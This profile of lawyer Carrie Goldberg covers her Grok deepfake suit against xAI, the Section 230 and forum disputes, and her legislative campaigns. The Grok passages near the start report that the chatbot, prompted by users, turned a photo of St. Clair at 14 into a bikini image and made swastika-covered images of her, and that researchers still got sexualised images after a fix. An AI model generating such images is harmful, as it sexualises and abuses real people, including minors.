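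Newsday reported that, according to St. Clair, Grok altered a photograph of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini. St. Clair, who is Jewish, says Grok also showed her as an adult in a bikini covered with swastikas. When she complained, X first told her the images didn't violate its policies, then promised to stop them. She says X later removed her paid subscription and stopped her from earning money from her account, while the images continued.

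Goldberg's claims against xAI include defective design, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). She also calls Grok a public nuisance. She argues that Section 230 does not protect xAI because material Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", according to the complaint, quoted by The Verge.

This is a stronger argument than the one Goldberg had in *Herrick*. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it treats anyone who helped create that information, even in part, as a provider. Herrick's former boyfriend wrote the fake profiles. A user who asks Grok to undress a woman supplies a photograph and a short instruction, and Grok produces the picture. xAI could reply that Grok is a tool, like photo-editing software, and that the user is the author. But the user's photograph was harmless,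 and Grok added the nudity that makes the new image abusive.

In the ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* (2026), Toronto lawyer David Himelfarb says the old defence that a company merely hosts users' content "is falling apart". That may be right for images like these, but winning on Section 230 wouldn't prove that Grok was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts haven't adopted a general rule on what AI companies owe the people their products harm, or on what counts as a defect.

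St. Clair can at least point to a safer design. The day before she sued, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing in places where that was illegal. Federal evidence rules generally don't let a claimant use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, but she could use it to show that the fix was possible if xAI denied that. The fix may not have worked well, since Nolan reports that the research group AI Forensics could still get sexualised images through Grok's own website.

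### The fight over Texas

The two sides have so far fought mainly over where to hold the case. xAI's terms of service contain a forum-selection clause, which fixes which courts will hear disputes. On the day St. Clair sued, xAI moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and filed its own suit in Texas, accusing her of breaking the clause. Delouya and Gold report in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* that xAI sought $75,000. A suit of this kind must involve more than that amount to be in federal court, so the figure may be a poor guide to what xAI thinks it lost. Goldberg called the countersuit "jolting" and said she had never seen a defendant do this.

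St. Clair argued that the terms didn't apply because she was suing over pictures made of her, not over her own use of X. But companies write these clauses broadly, and xAI's covered "any disputes" between it and St. Clair. It seems odd that a victim would have fewer choices because she has an account on the site where people abused her.

Mealey's reported on 20 January, in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026), that the New York judge had refused to grant immediate relief against xAI but had required the company to explain why the court shouldn't grant it later. The judge also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas. In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair*.

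On 23 June the New York court enforced the clause. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint to bind* (2026) explains that St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms. She asked the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, a rare order that would make the judge reverse the transfer, and asked the judge to pause it in the meantime. The judge refused because St. Clair hadn't shown that her petition was likely to succeed, as Mealey's reported on 8 July in *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The petition was still pending then. In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its countersuit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

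xAI has good reason to want Texas. Its terms favour the federal Northern District, where Republican presidents appointed 10 of the 11 active judges. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman calls this "a form of judge shopping". The move could also change the law that applies. When a court transfers a case to enforce a forum-selection clause, the new court uses its own rules to decide which state's law governs. Those rules might still point to New York, where St. Clair lives. If they point to Texas, she will have to prove that a safer alternative design existed, which is a stricter requirement than New York's general weighing of risk and usefulness.

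Other people suing over Grok have kept their cases out of Texas. On 13 August a California judge refused to transfer a privacy case because the notice on Grok's sign-up page was too inconspicuous to bind the plaintiff. In September another California judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. One of that case's four plaintiffs isn't alleged to have used X.

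The August ruling may not help future victims for long. Goldman points out in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that xAI could easily fix its sign-up page, for example by making users click separately to accept the terms. But a woman without an account could still argue that she never agreed to the terms.

### Hinge and the social media cases

On 16 December 2025, the firm announced a suit against the dating app Hinge for women it lists as Jane Doe 1 to 9. The case, filed in Colorado, concerns Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist who drugged and sexually assaulted women he met through dating apps. A court had already sentenced him to at least 158 years in prison. The women accuse Hinge and its owner, Match Group, of letting him stay on the app after women reported him.

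Hinge will probably say that deciding whom to ban is moderation, the same argument Herrick lost to. The women can reply that Hinge recommended him to new users after it had reason to know he was dangerous. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about matching in *Doe v. Grindr*, but courts in Colorado don't have to follow that decision.

In 2022 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, appointed Goldberg to the steering committee for a much larger group of lawsuits, which accuse Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube of addicting and harming young people. The committee helps coordinate the work of many law firms.

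In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers examined each app's features one at a time, rather than deciding whether the app as a whole was protected. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about recommending children's accounts to adult strangers.

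## Her public role, the laws she has sought and her critics

At hearings in 2021, 2024 and 2025, Goldberg asked Congress to rewrite Section 230, which judges can only narrow one case at a time. Few trial lawyers are invited that often. Her fame, which predates her lawsuits against technology companies, probably helped.

### Press, film and *Nobody's Victim*

Goldberg told Hendrix that people were calling her "the revenge porn lawyer" in 2014, when she had no clients and felt like an impostor. Talbot's *New Yorker* profile gave her a national audience in late 2016. *Netizens*, a 2018 documentary by Cynthia Lowen, followed her and two other women who had been targets of online harassment. She also consulted on *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a teenager's suicide, and joined a panel in a companion programme for its second season. In 2017, CBS and Sony were developing a series based on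 her life, but it seems never to have aired.

She wrote *Nobody's Victim* with the journalist Jeannine Amber, and Plume published it in August 2019. It mixes her clients' cases with her own story. In the last chapter, she gives a fuller reason for her work than she had before, writing that a doctor drugged and raped her in 2012, the year before the harassment. Amber encouraged her to include this account. Goldberg said her clients had set the example by describing such experiences in public court papers.

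The book sorts offenders into four types:

- "assholes", who mistreat vulnerable people for money or out of indifference;
- "psychos", who stalk and intimidate;
- "pervs", who enjoy sexual acts that the other person hasn't agreed to;
- "trolls", who enjoy causing suffering from behind anonymity.

The publisher kept the first type out of the subtitle of *Nobody's Victim*. On the book's website, Goldberg says people who recognise these patterns know how to fight back. A cease-and-desist letter, for example, may scare off a troll but do nothing to stop a psycho. She admits that the types overlap. They are a lawyer's rules of thumb rather than research findings.

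Reviewers mostly liked the book. In the *New York Times*, Kate Bolick was persuaded by its main argument, that federal law should protect sexual privacy as a right, but thought Goldberg could have left out well-known cases that weren't hers. Andi Zeisler of *Bitch* magazine praised the writing but had a more serious complaint, that Goldberg ignored the harm that laws meant to help victims can do. Zeisler's example was the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, which had a chilling effect on consensual sex work. That 2018 law removed part of Section 230's protection, and Goldberg wants to remove much more of it.

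### Laws on sexual images

Goldberg's first campaign was for a New York law against nonconsensual pornography. She told Hendrix that she spent most of her time on it when she opened her firm, and she worked on the bill that finally passed in 2019. The law made it a crime to share a sexual image of someone without their consent, but only if the sharer intended to harm them.

That requirement leaves a large gap, because a man who sells stolen pictures can say he wanted money, and one who shares them in a group chat can say he was showing off. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, where Goldberg is a board member, opposes such requirements, so the New York law looks like a compromise. Supporters of an intent requirement say it helps a law survive a free-speech challenge, but it may not be necessary, since the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law without one that October.

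Goldberg also worked on bills in other states, but it is hard to say how much of their wording is hers. Mary Anne Franks wrote the Initiative's model law and probably deserves more credit for the drafting. At the federal level, Goldberg supported the ENOUGH Act of 2017, which would have made nonconsensual pornography a federal crime. The bill failed, and Congress didn't create such a crime until the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025.

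In The Hill's *Taking on 'pervs' and tech giants in the name of abuse victims*, Goldberg said that 49 states had criminalised nonconsensual pornography, and that the main social media companies had banned it in a "domino effect" in 2015 and 2016. She said far fewer people now came to her with the problem. Her caseload is a poor measure of how common the abuse is, because victims can now report a picture to a large platform without a lawyer, though being able to do so would itself be an improvement on 2014.

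She has endorsed many more bills than she has written. According to Iyer (2025), in *Transcript*, she told senators that families wanted both the SHIELD Act, another bill against nonconsensual pornography, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care towards children. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it.

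### Her case against Section 230

The day after her book came out, she published *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), an essay partly adapted from the book, in which she argued that Congress must fix Section 230. She made the argument at greater length in the *Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (2021), which she gave to a House subcommittee.

Congress expected websites to police themselves once they no longer had to fear lawsuits over their users' posts. Goldberg says the opposite happened, because a company that can't be sued has little reason to pay for moderators or safety features. She thinks advertising made this worse, because when sites stopped charging subscriptions, users became what the companies sold, and keeping them safe mattered less.

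Her own evidence suggests that this is too sweeping. Scruff and Jack'd, two other dating apps, had the same immunity as Grindr, yet both banned Herrick's former boyfriend. Section 230 allows companies to be careless, but many take some care anyway, if only to keep their users and advertisers.

She also argues that immunity denies injured people the chance to seek compensation in court and deprives the public of the documents that lawsuits uncover. She told the Senate that the Omegle case had produced 60,000 documents before it settled. Justice Clarence Thomas cited *Herrick* in 2020 when he argued that courts had stretched Section 230 too far. Thomas agreed with the Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case before it, although Goldberg described his opinion as a dissent.

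Critics usually object that removing immunity would overwhelm companies with lawsuits. Goldberg replied that removing immunity doesn't make anyone liable, because claimants would still have to prove their cases. Lawyers in injury cases usually get paid only if they win, so they avoid weak cases. Her firm spent more than $1 million worth of lawyers' time on *Herrick* and lost. She added that companies could still file motions to dismiss, and that 34 states had anti-SLAPP laws like the one under which Katie Hill had lost her case earlier that year.

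This is a good answer about frivolous suits, but a weaker one about cases where a judge can't tell from the complaint whether a company was careless. Without Section 230, more of those cases would go on to evidence gathering, as Goldberg wants, but small companies fear that expensive stage. Anti-SLAPP laws wouldn't always help these companies, since the Second Circuit held in 2020 that California's doesn't apply in federal court.

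### The bill she wrote

C.A. Goldberg, PLLC's *Carrie Goldberg to testify on CDA230 and antisocial business practices* presented the Herrick Act Against Violence Online as the firm's own proposal, and she attached a full draft to her 2021 testimony. Congress hasn't enacted it. The bill would:

- protect companies only from claims about users' "speech", where the present law says "information";
- remove immunity from a company that purposefully promotes or facilitates crime;
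- remove it when a company has actual notice of criminal material and fails to take it down, report it where required or preserve the evidence;
- allow claims over defective products, child sexual abuse, cyberstalking and wrongful death.

The rule on notice is the easiest part of Goldberg's draft to defend. American law has long treated bookshops similarly. A shop generally isn't liable for what is in its books, but it can be if it knows what they contain. People could send false notices to get lawful posts removed. The draft reduces this risk by covering only material that breaks federal criminal law, though a cautious company might still delete anything doubtful.

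Her definition of a content provider would have a much larger effect, because it includes any company that "algorithmically directs" what someone else wrote. A site that recommended a defamatory post would count as a provider of that post and lose its immunity for it. Most large platforms rank or recommend nearly everything they show. Goldberg told the subcommittee that sites hosting defamation deserve immunity, but many would lose it under her draft.

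Of the bills other people had proposed, Goldberg thought the SAFE TECH Act would help her clients most, partly because it would make companies prove that Section 230 applied to them. The bill made an exception for claims under stalking laws, but she pointed out that New York's stalking law is purely criminal, so victims there have to sue for something else, such as negligence. She wanted the exception to depend on what had happened to the victim rather than on which law the victim sued under.

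In 2024, she supported a bipartisan proposal to end Section 230 after a set period. The *Written Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (2024) again described clients "locked out of the courts". The proposal is hard to reconcile with her view that the law should still cover defamation, unless she expected the deadline to force Congress to write a narrower replacement. She was also inconsistent in 2026, when she told Hendrix that she had "always kind of been a Section 230 abolitionist", then said she didn't particularly hate the law as written and favoured reform through litigation. She probably thinks Section 230 should cover only claims about speech, and would probably support almost any bill that weakens it.

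### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has opposed her in both Grindr cases. It has called her account of Section 230 an "oversimplification" and one of her lawsuits "dangerous" to free speech. In their *Herrick* brief, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (EFF and CDT, 2018) argued that Section 230 keeps the internet open to people without money or technical skill. EFF later welcomed the ruling in *Doe v. Grindr*, saying that weaker immunity would give dating apps more reason to censor their users and that victims could hold the perpetrators responsible rather than the apps. Reason (2019) quoted two EFF staff members who made a similar point about *Herrick* and wanted the police to get "smarter about online harassment".

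Goldberg has accused EFF of lobbying for large technology companies. EFF often opposes the same companies over privacy, and even if she were right about its motives, that wouldn't show its argument was wrong.

The facts support Goldberg's side of the dispute about other remedies. Neither the police nor an order of protection stopped men from coming to Herrick's door, and the convictions in *Doe v. Grindr* came too late to protect the boy. Punishing an attacker also doesn't show whether the company could have prevented the attack.

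EFF has better evidence about the effects on lawful speech. Days after Congress passed the 2018 sex trafficking law that Zeisler mentioned, Craigslist closed its whole personal ads section, including ads that had nothing to do with trafficking. By March 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office, federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence in just one case. Goldberg's much broader changes would very likely also cause some sites to remove lawful material.

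At the 2024 hearing, Kate Tummarello, who leads a trade association for technology start-ups, argued that the cost of fighting lawsuits would push companies to remove "speech people don't like" even if they won their cases, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Goldberg replied that technology companies argue that "everything is speech", no matter how much they promote it.

Goldberg and EFF also disagree about values. Goldberg counts the closure of Omegle among her firm's greatest victories, although adults who used it lawfully lost it too. She considers that loss small compared with what happened to A.M., while EFF gives much more weight to people who lose a place to talk despite doing nothing wrong. Better data on how platforms respond to lawsuits would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because the two sides would still differ on how much lawful conversation is worth giving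 up to prevent an assault.

Goldberg told Hendrix that two of her opponents, the technology site Techdirt and Eric Goldman, had helped her sharpen her lawsuits, and she called such critics "the best jury imaginable".

### AI products

In February 2025, Goldberg urged senators to pass the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes. A year later, she told Hendrix that she had spent about five years trying to stop being known as "the revenge porn lawyer", and that AI had brought her back to the subject. Her firm had several cases of children making sexual deepfakes of other children. She thought Grok was worse because X's users could create an image and publish it to a huge audience on the same platform.

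She said her claims for St. Clair were almost identical to those in *Herrick*. She also complained that X was arguing that its "robot's output is free speech". If courts accept that defence, repealing Section 230 won't remove it, because it rests on the First Amendment.

Critics make the same point about Section 230 reform in general. Hendrix raised it when he asked Goldberg about a Senate bill that would treat recommendation algorithms more like physical products. She said the bill would be useful but probably wasn't essential, and that judges needed "unambiguous guidance" that a case could proceed. Congress can give them that guidance on Section 230 and product liability, but judges would still have to apply the Constitution.

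### The firm in 2026

Goldberg still runs the firm and argues cases, and she says it has represented more than 1,000 people. She told The Hill that she learned to run a business only in 2016, when the firm's finances were poor and three girls who had been sexually assaulted needed her for a long case against New York City's Department of Education.

By about 2024, Goldberg's office had seven lawyers. The firm's *Our Crew* page listed Naomi Leeds and Aaron Stark as partners in November 2024. Laura Hecht-Felella, who had worked on technology and civil rights at the Brennan Center for Justice, was a partner by March 2025. The associates included Roxanne Rimonte, Katie McKay and Zaynah Chaudhury. The firm had also taken over Laura Dunn's national Title IX practice and hired Katie Brennan to lead its work on legislation.

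In October 2026, the website of C.A. Goldberg, PLLC listed these practice areas:

- injuries caused by technology companies;
- victims' rights, including cases about deepfakes and AI;
- Title IX;
- discrimination and harassment at work;
- the defence of survivors accused of defamation;
- the protection of abortion providers from harassment and threats.

Goldberg received her main awards between 2017 and 2021. EPIC gave her its Privacy Champion Award in 2017, a domestic violence legal organisation honoured her in 2020, and Day One, which works against dating abuse, gave her its Trailblazer award in 2021. Super Lawyers has listed her in its directory every year from 2021 to 2026, based partly on recognition by other lawyers.

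C.A. Goldberg, PLLC claims the longest record of product liability cases against technology companies. Its *Big Tech & Social Media Injuries* cites Goldberg's work in 2014 for an eighth-grade girl whose images had spread from an app that was supposed to make them disappear. Goldberg sent the company a demand letter and soon won a six-figure settlement. This was an early use of the theory, but the demand letter was not litigation. Goldberg also told Hendrix that *Herrick*, filed in January 2017, was the first case to use such product liability claims. However, a Georgia couple had sued Snapchat over its speed filter in 2016, in what became a negligent design case, so she may not have been the first.
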